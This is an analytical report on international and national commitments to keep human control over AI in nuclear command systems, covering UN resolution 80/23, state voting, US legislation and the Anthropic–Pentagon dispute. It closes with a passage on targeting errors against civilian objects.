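The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, is the text that deals most directly with the subject. Mexico opened consultations on it in July 2025 and introduced it in October in the First Committee, where member states discuss disarmament. The draft lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025. It has four numbered paragraphs and a preamble that gives the reasons for them.

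In paragraph 1, the Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. This wording implies that some of these systems will contain AI. A state could install a neural network in its warning centre and still comply, as long as people controlled and oversaw the centre. The Assembly does not define control or oversight, so a state might also claim to comply if an officer merely confirmed whatever the machine reported.

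In paragraph 2, the Assembly is more specific but only "urges" nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that people will control any command system with AI in it, and that such a system "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This is hard to reconcile with the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose. They could reply that the president had already made the decision, so whether the two conflict depends largely on what "initiate" means.

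It is also unclear which states paragraph 2 addresses. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the term "nuclear-weapon State" covers only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that the request does not apply to them. States that adopt such policies may inform other governments about them, but the Assembly made this voluntary and subject to national security.

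In paragraph 3, the Assembly says that common understandings and confidence-building measures are urgently needed, and that states would work them out in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. Paragraph 4 put the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate tells the other delegates that the draft proposes no new process and has no budgetary implications.

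The preamble expresses two main concerns about AI. One is that it could weaken human control, distort the information people act on and leave them less time, above all when they decide whether to launch. The other is that technical limits could lead to accidental use, because a system that malfunctions, or that an attacker exploits or breaks into, could produce misleading results. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this second passage. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate objects that the passage seems to confuse general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI, and that it might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

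The Swiss distinction matters for strict separation because an attacker can break into a network that has no AI on it. The passage addresses the danger of a false picture more directly than the rest of the resolution does, but it treats malfunction and intrusion as limitations of AI. It does not mention the power, cloud or satellite services that command shares with civilians. It also lists automation bias as affecting training data and algorithm design, although the bias normally occurs in the people paragraph 1 relies on for control.

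The Assembly's resolution includes no test for deciding which functions AI may perform and no means of checking what states do. It covers only nuclear weapons, so it does not apply to AI that selects targets for conventional missiles.

Despite the word "demands", the Assembly can only recommend how states should run their armed forces. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, confirms that the resolution is not legally binding. Only paragraph 4 had a direct effect, because the Assembly controls its own agenda.

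### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The General Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but the Central African Republic had also voted against it in the committee.

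No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The table gives their reasons. Russia's come from its own statement, and the others' come from the RSIS analysis.

| State | Vote in the Assembly | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | The resolution is premature, and nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter first |
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text does not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command |
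| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other nuclear-weapon states |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omits AI risks outside nuclear command and ignores differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | Neither mentioned this draft when explaining other votes on 30 October 2025 |
| India | Abstained | Did not mention this draft when explaining other votes on 30 October 2025 |

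Russia's delegate also argued that states share no definition of AI or human control, so any commitment would be open to conflicting interpretations. The objection is fair for human control, since the whole resolution depends on that term. The lack of a definition of AI matters less because paragraph 1 applies to command systems whether or not they contain AI, so a state can't avoid it by calling its software something else.

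The three Western opponents' objection about balance had some merit. The preamble mentions opportunities only for using AI to support disarmament, for example by improving verification, and doesn't acknowledge that AI might make warning more accurate. Several states without nuclear weapons raised similar objections. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities, while Australia voted in favour but wanted more on what AI could contribute. Egypt also voted in favour, but it regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original ambition to win support, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back" anyway.

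France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution even though its preamble cites their own policies on human control with approval. It takes note of a promise by France and the United Kingdom to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions", and of an American promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The three votes should therefore not be read as a rejection of human control. RSIS suggests that the countries wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even non-binding ones. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, likewise concludes that the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid future commitments that might constrain them. These are inferences about motive, but they fit the record, because the governments had already made these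 promises in their own words and the resolution would have had them report to others on how they keep them.

### The wider UN debate on military AI

Resolution 80/23 refers to the earlier resolution 79/239 of 24 December 2024, which deals with military AI in general. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the First Committee approved the draft in 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against. The resolution encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and to share knowledge with developing countries voluntarily. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. Like resolution 80/23, it is not binding, and it sets no rule for nuclear command.

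In 2025 the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a successor to the 2024 resolution, and the General Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported the 2024 text, voted against it, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning of a regime designed to bring "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution was far more modest. It convened three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026, which the UN disarmament office was to summarise for the Assembly's session that autumn.

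China, France and the United Kingdom neither opposed this broader text nor abstained on it, so their resistance was narrower than that of the United States. They tolerated a UN discussion of military AI in general but did not support a text about their nuclear command systems.

Military AI also comes up in the UN's talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons on 5 September 2026, a first step towards negotiating a possible treaty. Such a treaty might eventually affect some automated missile defences, but it would be less likely to cover a decision-support system that ranks threats or proposes strikes, because a person still orders the attack. Resolution 79/239, on military AI, requested views mainly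 on matters other than autonomous weapons, which kept the two subjects apart.

Resolution 80/23 created an agenda item for the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. During the First Committee's debate on 19 October, India's representative, Manish Tewari, acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and said that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). India had abstained on resolution 80/23 a year earlier but was willing to state this principle in its own name. As Tewari put it, the principle covers the launch decision but not the warning systems. It is unclear whether the committee later adopted a second resolution on the subject, which the agenda item did not require.

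### The Chinese–American affirmation of 2024

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was political and created no treaty obligation. It matters because the two countries rarely agree on nuclear issues and because it gave other states wording they could quote.

The affirmation covers only the decision to use the weapons, while the French and British promise also covers the work of informing that decision. Neither rules out AI or specifies how much a person must do to count as being in control.

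The two governments had little opportunity to build on it. China held arms-control talks with the United States in 2023 but suspended them in 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, according to Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين... لكن هل يتحوّل إلى اتفاق؟*, which summarizes an analysis by the American magazine Responsible Statecraft. By September 2026 the two countries disagreed about AI in the UN Security Council, where the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

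A better opportunity came on 19 November 2026, when Xi met Presidents Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. Two days earlier, Kimball had suggested a binding declaration on human control over nuclear use, as well as technical talks on reducing the risks of AI in nuclear and military systems, according to TASS's *Russian, Chinese, US leaders could agree on new nuclear arms limitation measures*. The declaration would have made a political affirmation binding and added Russia to it.

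The three leaders agreed to less. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, mentions no pledge about AI. Lebanon24 adds that the declaration contained no timetable or agenda. It also left out the crisis-communication arrangements that Xi had proposed. The dialogue could take up AI, but these reports do not record the leaders renewing the 2024 affirmation.

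Some steps the three countries could take next would reduce the danger of false warning without mentioning AI. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests an agreement to notify one another before certain missile and space launches. Russia already has such agreements with both China and the United States. An officer who knew about a planned test would have information from outside the sensor network, which could help if the sensors or their software were wrong. The think tank also proposes that China set up a round-the-clock risk reduction centre like those in Washington and Moscow. In September 2001, the United States used its centre to reassure the Kremlin that heightened US defences were not aimed at Russia.

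The five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT also discuss nuclear risks together, and Lebanon24 notes that China has taken part. Russia demands that nuclear-armed states talk first, which suggests a small forum of this kind. Such a forum would bring together people who know how their own systems work, but the states that most dislike outside scrutiny would set the terms, and four of the nine nuclear-armed states would be absent.

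### REAIM, the NPT and the ban treaty

The Netherlands and South Korea launched the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a legally non-binding *Blueprint for Action*. It calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. On paper, this covers more of the command system than the affirmation Biden and Xi made two months later. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

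The NPT, by contrast, is binding, and its parties include the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises. It obliges its parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but contains no rule about AI. The parties could have added a political commitment on AI at their 2026 Review Conference. Such conferences normally adopt a final document by consensus, so a single government can block it. Midway through the conference, Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) observed that it was echoing the tensions and conflicts outside. It ended in May without agreement, as Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes, so any wording on AI in its drafts has no standing as an agreed text.

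The failure also weakened paragraph 3 of General Assembly resolution 80/23, which asked states to develop common understandings at meetings of parties to existing treaties. The NPT conference was the obvious place to do that.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, has been in force since January 2021 and has 75 parties. At the end of their first review conference, on 4 December 2026, the parties agreed on a warning that AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could increase nuclear risks. They also called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says 26 other countries attended as signatories and 46 as observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

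The treaty binds only its parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. Their declaration is a political appeal to states outside the treaty. Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had nonetheless influenced the nuclear powers. She pointed to a new British inquiry concerning veterans of Britain's nuclear tests and a broader French compensation law for victims of France's tests. Both steps coincided with the conference, but they concern harm from past tests and are not evidence that the declaration will change how anyone uses AI in command.

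Supporters of such declarations can still believe that AI is useful in warning. At a forum held before the conference, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that fast processing could leave people less time to deliberate and defuse a crisis. He also accepted that AI might improve situational awareness and identify threats more accurately (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Mexico led the work on resolution 80/23, and his remarks help explain why that text calls for control instead of a ban.

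### Launch, warning and shared infrastructure

| Text | Legal force | States that made or endorsed the commitment | Part of the command system covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/239 (2024) | Recommendation | Adopted by the General Assembly for all UN members | Military AI in general, with no nuclear rule |
| REAIM *Blueprint for Action* (2024) | Political commitment | About sixty endorsing states | Actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision |
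| Biden–Xi affirmation (2024) | Political commitment | China and the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Resolution 80/23 (2025) | Recommendation | Adopted by the General Assembly, with no nuclear-armed state in favour | Command, control and communications |
| Shenzhen declaration (2026) | Political commitment | China, Russia and the United States | Nuclear risks in general |
| Ban-treaty declaration (2026) | Political appeal | Parties to the treaty, none of them nuclear-armed | Command, communications and early warning |

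The texts with the broadest coverage tend to have the least support from nuclear-armed states. Only the parties to the nuclear ban treaty explicitly mention early warning. General Assembly Resolution 80/23 probably covers it, since early warning is normally considered part of nuclear command, control and communications, but a government that wanted to exempt its radars could point out that the resolution does not mention them. The Biden–Xi affirmation comes from the two states whose participation would matter most in any future agreement, but it does not cover early warning.

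None of these commitments requires a state to keep nuclear command off infrastructure that civilians use. In resolution 80/23, "communications" covers the networks that carry warnings and orders, including commercial ones, but the Assembly asks only for human control over them. A government could meet that request while sending warning data through a cloud service that a hospital also uses.

On 25 November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian-led draft on AI and development by 79 votes to 57, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). CNews reports that the draft expressly excludes military uses. If a company and a nuclear command used the same model, the draft would apply to the company's use and resolution 80/23 to the military's, but neither text deals with a fault that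 passes between the two uses.

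## What the nuclear-armed states have committed themselves to

International texts let each government decide how AI may be used in its nuclear command, so national promises and laws matter more. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons in some form. None of their statements rules out using AI for warning or planning, and none requires nuclear command systems to be kept off infrastructure that civilians use.

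### What each state has said

The table separates three stages of nuclear use. Informing covers the warnings, analysis and options that reach a leader. Deciding is the leader's choice, and executing turns that choice into a launch. Most of the wording comes from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Latest statement found | Key words | Legal force | Stages covered |
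|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National report to the NPT Review Conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Political commitment, alongside a statement of policy in a 2024 law | Informing, deciding and executing |
| Russia | National report to the NPT Review Conference, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | Political commitment | Nuclear weapons in general, with no stage named |
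| China | White paper on arms control, November 2025 | Humans "take the ultimate responsibility" | Political commitment | Weapons systems in general. The 2024 affirmation with the United States covers deciding |
| United Kingdom | Endorsement of the REAIM *Blueprint for Action*, September 2024 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Political commitment | Informing, deciding and executing |
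| France | National report to the NPT Review Conference, 2026 | Refers back to the 2022 promise of "human control and involvement" | Political commitment | Informing, deciding and executing |
| India | Foreign Secretary's speech to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026, with a similar statement at the UN in October | Decisions "will remain under human control" | Political commitment | Deciding |
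| Pakistan | Reply to UN resolution 79/239, which dates from December 2024 | "a principle Pakistan supports" | Political support for the principle | Deciding. Its endorsement of the REAIM blueprint adds informing and executing |
| Israel | None found | – | – | – |
| North Korea | None found | – | – | – |

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found no clear official position from India, Russia, Israel or North Korea in October 2025. India and Russia have each since made one public, but the Arms Control Association still listed none for Israel or North Korea in July 2026. Israel has a particular reason for silence, since it does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons and a promise about controlling them would imply that it has them. The lack of a statement is not evidence that Israel or North Korea lets AI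 into its command system.

Russia's promise is broad enough that a human role can be "decisive" while software carries out most of the steps, as it did in Perimeter. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces called replacing a human in the decision "currently impractical", because nobody had fully studied the AI that his forces were introducing for routine tasks. This objection is to the current state of the technology, so it could disappear as the technology improves.

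China's white paper concerns AI in weapons, and the sentence the Arms Control Association quotes does not mention warning systems. China's 2024 affirmation with the United States is more specific about nuclear use, but it is unclear whether either country has acted on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, updated on 19 November 2026.

India's promise about "decisions" might cover little of its nuclear command process, judging by the structure it has published. Only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and a separate executive council gives it information and advice. India could use AI throughout the executive council's work without breaking its promise. Pakistan has endorsed wording that also covers information and advice, but it would have to honour that wording with less warning time than almost any other state. After India fired cruise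 missiles at a Pakistani air base in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this time pressure as a strong incentive to add AI.

In June 2022 the British government promised that "human political control" of its nuclear weapons would continue whatever use it made of AI. In August it joined France and the United States in a paper that extended the commitment to human control to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. In 2025, when a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command, the Ministry of Defence replied that research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way, but did not say what it would permit.

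### How the American promise came about

Chris McGuire, who worked for a national commission on AI and then at the White House, traces the American wording to his own suggestion in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview. In mid-2021 he proposed stating that the United States would not use AI to make nuclear decisions. Pentagon staff found this strange and wondered why anyone would want to. McGuire thinks the idea got into official policy partly because they had more pressing things to argue about.

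In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a person in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, said in an interview that this was the first such official policy among the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT. But Britain's June 2022 strategy and the joint paper of August 2022 have earlier dates in the Arms Control Association's list.

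McGuire says it is "profoundly wrong" to read the promise as meant to keep AI out of NC3, and he expects AI to bring large benefits for early warning. He wanted to protect the president's decision to use the weapons. His account is valuable because he was there, though he was one official among many and others may have understood the sentence more strictly.

He also thinks that once a nuclear war had started, AI might make many of the later decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 review, which applies to "all cases" and to ending nuclear use as well as starting it. Vaddi raises a related problem, in which a president approves an attack option and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike the individual targets without anyone approving each strike. He says that no American nuclear delivery system works this way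 now, but that people may see advantages in it over the next thirty years.

The Trump administration kept the promise in its 2026 report to the NPT conference but changed the wording. The Biden version required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision, while the new one requires a human in the loop for informing and executing it. Dropping "critical" could extend the promise to every step that informs the president, but dropping "all actions" might mean that one person somewhere in the process is enough. The Arms Control Association reads the new sentence as reaffirming the old policy, and there is no public sign that the administration intended a change. The U.S. government cited the report at the conference as an example of transparency and held a side event to discuss it.

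The promise does not cover conventional weapons. For those, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets a lower standard, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon, which can then operate by itself. On that reading, a commander who switched an interceptor battery to automatic mode could comply without approving each shot.

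### What Congress has enacted

Unlike a posture review, which a president can change without asking Congress, a law stays in force until Congress changes it. The main American law on AI in nuclear command is section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for the fiscal year 2025, an annual act that sets defence policy and authorises spending. The House approved the act by 281 votes to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14, and Biden signed it on 23 December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*.

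Section 1638, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, has two parts. The first is a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that imposes no requirements. Congress welcomes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks, and asks for particular care that AI doesn't make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

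The other part is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress says this could happen if AI interfered with how the weapons function, with the checks that an order really comes from the command authorities, or with the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decision. A positive action is something a person must do before a weapon can be launched.

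Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a press release from an advocacy group that helped draft section 1638, overstates the section's effect in claiming that it ensures human control. Congress wrote "should not" rather than "may not" and included no penalty or reporting duty. The section's reference to human action covers the execution of an order but not the warning that leads to one. Encode is right that the section allows AI in early warning, since nothing in it forbids this. But Congress praised AI for making warning networks more secure, which could mean defending them against hackers rather than letting AI interpret the sensors.

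Trump signed the act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025, as the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* notes. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe nearly two dozen AI provisions in it. Several could affect nuclear command indirectly:

- **Advanced AI.** A committee of senior Pentagon officials must report by 31 January 2027 on how to adopt and govern advanced AI, including ways to keep appropriate decisions with people. By the end of June 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set it up.
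- **Testing.** The Pentagon must develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- **Security.** The Pentagon must write security standards for AI suppliers that deal with tampering and with attackers who corrupt training data.
- **Waivers.** The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it waives the review of an autonomous weapon under directive 3000.09.

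The security standards come closest to addressing the problem of shared infrastructure, because a supplier's corrupted model could reach both military and civilian customers. But the 500-user threshold might exempt a specialised tool in a warning centre, where few people work but an error could have grave consequences. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117* summarises a further provision on AI research at the agency responsible for nuclear warheads. None of these provisions covers who or what may order a launch.

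The 2026 act also bans some foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Congress can therefore prohibit AI outright, but it has done so based on where a product comes from, not on what it would do in nuclear command.

### Bills to forbid an automated launch

In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, three Democrats and a Republican, tried to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons. A similar ban appeared in 2026 in a bill with a better chance of passing, the fiscal 2027 defence act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft, finished on 10 June, would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

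This would be much firmer than section 1638 and would rule out a system that detected an attack and chose to retaliate by itself. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would be harder to classify, because they argue that the president has already decided. A court or a future administration might accept that argument unless Congress defined "decision" to cover such a system.

The committee did not adopt a ban on using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. It added general rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. These would require that operators can supervise and stop a system, that the system records how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon keeps a register of failures and near misses.

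The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This covers more of the process than the Senate's ban on automated launch, but the Pentagon would write the guidelines itself.

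Neither version had become law by late November 2026. The legislation-tracking website BillTrack50 records that on 23 July senators withdrew a motion to begin considering their version. The Congressional Research Service still described both as committee bills on 19 November. The ban would leave AI in warning and planning legal.

### The Pentagon's push for speed

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set very different priorities in the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026. Basumallik and colleagues quote its slogan, "speed wins", and its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the extent to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. Hegseth also ordered the department to require suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models.

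The quoted passages do not mention nuclear weapons, and four months later the administration repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop. It can follow both policies by leaving a person in place and rapidly adding AI to the work around that person. But the two policies deal with error differently. Under a strategy that tolerates imperfect alignment, the Pentagon can release an office assistant early and correct it after complaints, but it might not get the chance to correct a nuclear warning system after an error.

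Testing could make the two policies easier to reconcile, but it is falling behind. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. That period ended in early October, about eight months before the Pentagon's assessment framework is due. Liang adds that the administration's budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate committee wants the same office to check that autonomous weapons and military AI work in realistic conditions.

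### One case under each wording

An AI system in a warning centre might receive satellite and radar reports of 200 moving objects, including debris, a satellite launch and possibly an attack. It would score each object and show the ten it rates most threatening to an officer, who would have two minutes to report to the commanders advising the president. If the AI scored the satellite launch too high, it could cause a false alarm. If it ranked a real warhead 150th, the officer might never look at it.

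A promise of human control over "the decision" to use nuclear weapons permits all of this. It would even permit the military to remove the officer and send the AI's assessment straight to the president's advisers, because the president would still decide. The Biden–Xi affirmation and India's statement both have this limitation.

A promise covering "all actions critical to informing" the decision goes further, but how much further depends on which actions count as critical. If only the report to the commanders is critical, the officer must stay to authorise it, but the AI can rank the objects without human approval. If the ranking is critical too, a person must also approve that, and a meaningful check would include the 190 objects that the AI left off the screen. With two minutes for 200 objects, the officer would have 0.6 seconds for each, so the centre would need more staff, more time or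 a simpler way of filtering the data.

Even the stricter interpretation would allow the AI to stay as long as people checked its work. No government has said which interpretation it accepts. Su and colleagues found that states have not specified which actions are critical, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States develop criteria for exactly how and when to keep people in the loop.

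The other American texts and strict separation lead to different results in the same case:

| Rule | Effect on the AI that ranks objects |
|---|---|
| US report to the NPT conference (2026) | A person must be in the loop for informing the president, but it is unclear whether that person must check the ranking |
| Section 1638 (in force) | No specific requirement, because the rule on human action concerns executing an order |
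| Senate committee's launch ban (not law) | Allowed, provided the AI does not decide to launch |
| House committee's guidelines (not law) | The Pentagon would have to set rules if the ranking influenced a decision to use force |
| Strict separation | Not allowed |

Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the human-control wording for another reason. When the United States sought support for a political declaration on military AI in 2023, it dropped a sentence on human control over nuclear use after officials from non-nuclear states questioned it. Su and colleagues report that these officials privately worried the sentence would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. They object to the weapons themselves, so a better definition of human control would not satisfy them.

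### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies also set limits on military uses of AI. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) recounts that in July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for advanced AI models. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's main model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 26 February that he strongly supported using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. He made exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, because he believed AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases. McGuire understands the objection to autonomous weapons as temporary, based on Anthropic's view that the technology isn't ready.

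Pentagon officials replied that they had no intention of using AI for domestic surveillance and that unmanned weapons would always be under human oversight. They objected to a private company deciding how the armed forces used a product. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon would not let a technology company "decide Americans' civil liberties". On this account, the two sides disagreed more about who had the right to forbid these uses than about the uses themselves.

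During the negotiations, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would object to Claude's use in nuclear operations, such as helping to shoot down enemy missiles in a nuclear war. Amodei reportedly said it would not. Klare notes that neither man elaborated, so the exchange leaves a good deal unclear. Helping an officer to prioritise incoming missiles would be decision support, while firing interceptors without anyone's approval would look much more like the autonomous weapons that Anthropic wanted to exclude.

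Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic. He writes that the company had rejected contract changes that would remove its safeguards, whereas Klare describes it as insisting on limits. The difference affects who seems to have started the dispute, but neither writer suggests that it was over nuclear command. If the reported answer is accurate, Anthropic was willing to let Claude contribute to missile defence in a nuclear war, so its position offers little support for strict separation.

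### What a supplier can and cannot prevent

A supplier can refuse to sell a model for a particular use and can end the contract if the customer breaks its terms. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may also be able to detect or block some requests. The dispute also made public some disagreements about military AI that the Pentagon had kept secret. Klare points out that officials had released very little information about the four awards until then.

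If one company refuses the work, another can still do it. Google supplied software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to search drone footage for enemy hideouts. After thousands of employees signed a petition against it, Google gave up the contract. General Shanahan, who ran Maven at the time, gave the work to the technology company Palantir. The system later combined many kinds of data and spread to American forces across the Middle East. Trump's June memorandum calls for models from several suppliers, which would make the Pentagon even less dependent on any one company.

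Contract terms are also poorly suited to indirect uses, such as an intelligence summary that later reaches a nuclear adviser. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover the summary, and the supplier might never learn where it went on a classified network. A ban on nuclear use also would not stop a fault in a shared cloud service from affecting both a hospital and a command centre. To prevent that, the supplier would have to keep military and civilian customers on separate equipment, which restrictions on use do not require.

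If the Pentagon accepts only contracts that allow "any lawful use", a supplier is left to choose whether to sell. The limits on use would then come from the law and the government's own policy. The law on AI in nuclear command is so far mainly section 1638, in which Congress said what AI "should not" compromise but did not forbid any particular use.

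## Whether AI mistakes hospitals, companies and airliners for military targets

The promises and laws on nuclear command barely cover conventional missiles and bombs, and AI already helps choose targets for those. Strikes on a hospital, a school and an airliner show how armed forces that rely on computers end up attacking civilians. No published investigation has shown that a trained classifier labelled a civilian object as military in any of these three cases. The errors came mainly from old records, misread displays and haste. The clearest mistakes by a machine are those of the Patriot air-defence system in 2003, but its software followed rules that engineers had written.

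### How a civilian object becomes a target

Software can recognise a warehouse correctly and still be wrong about whether it is a lawful target. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A company's warehouse may meet this test one month and fail it the next. A satellite can photograph the roof and the lorries outside, but it can't show who is renting the building.

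Planned strikes usually begin with a database entry. An analyst records a building's coordinates and function, sometimes years before a war. Planners later retrieve the entry, rank it against others, choose a weapon and send the proposal to lawyers and commanders. The crew fires at the coordinates. If the entry is wrong, every later reviewer can miss the error because they all start from the same description.

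Outdated or wrong map data caused one of the best-known mistakes of this kind. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but worked out its location wrongly from street addresses. The military databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its previous address, so a faster computer would only have sent the same wrong coordinates to the bomber sooner.

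Objects that look alike cause identification errors even when the data are current. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul followed an aid worker's white Toyota for hours and mistook the water containers he was loading for explosives. The strike killed ten civilians. People made that mistake, but an AI classifier would have had to work from the same overhead view, in which water containers and explosives look much alike.

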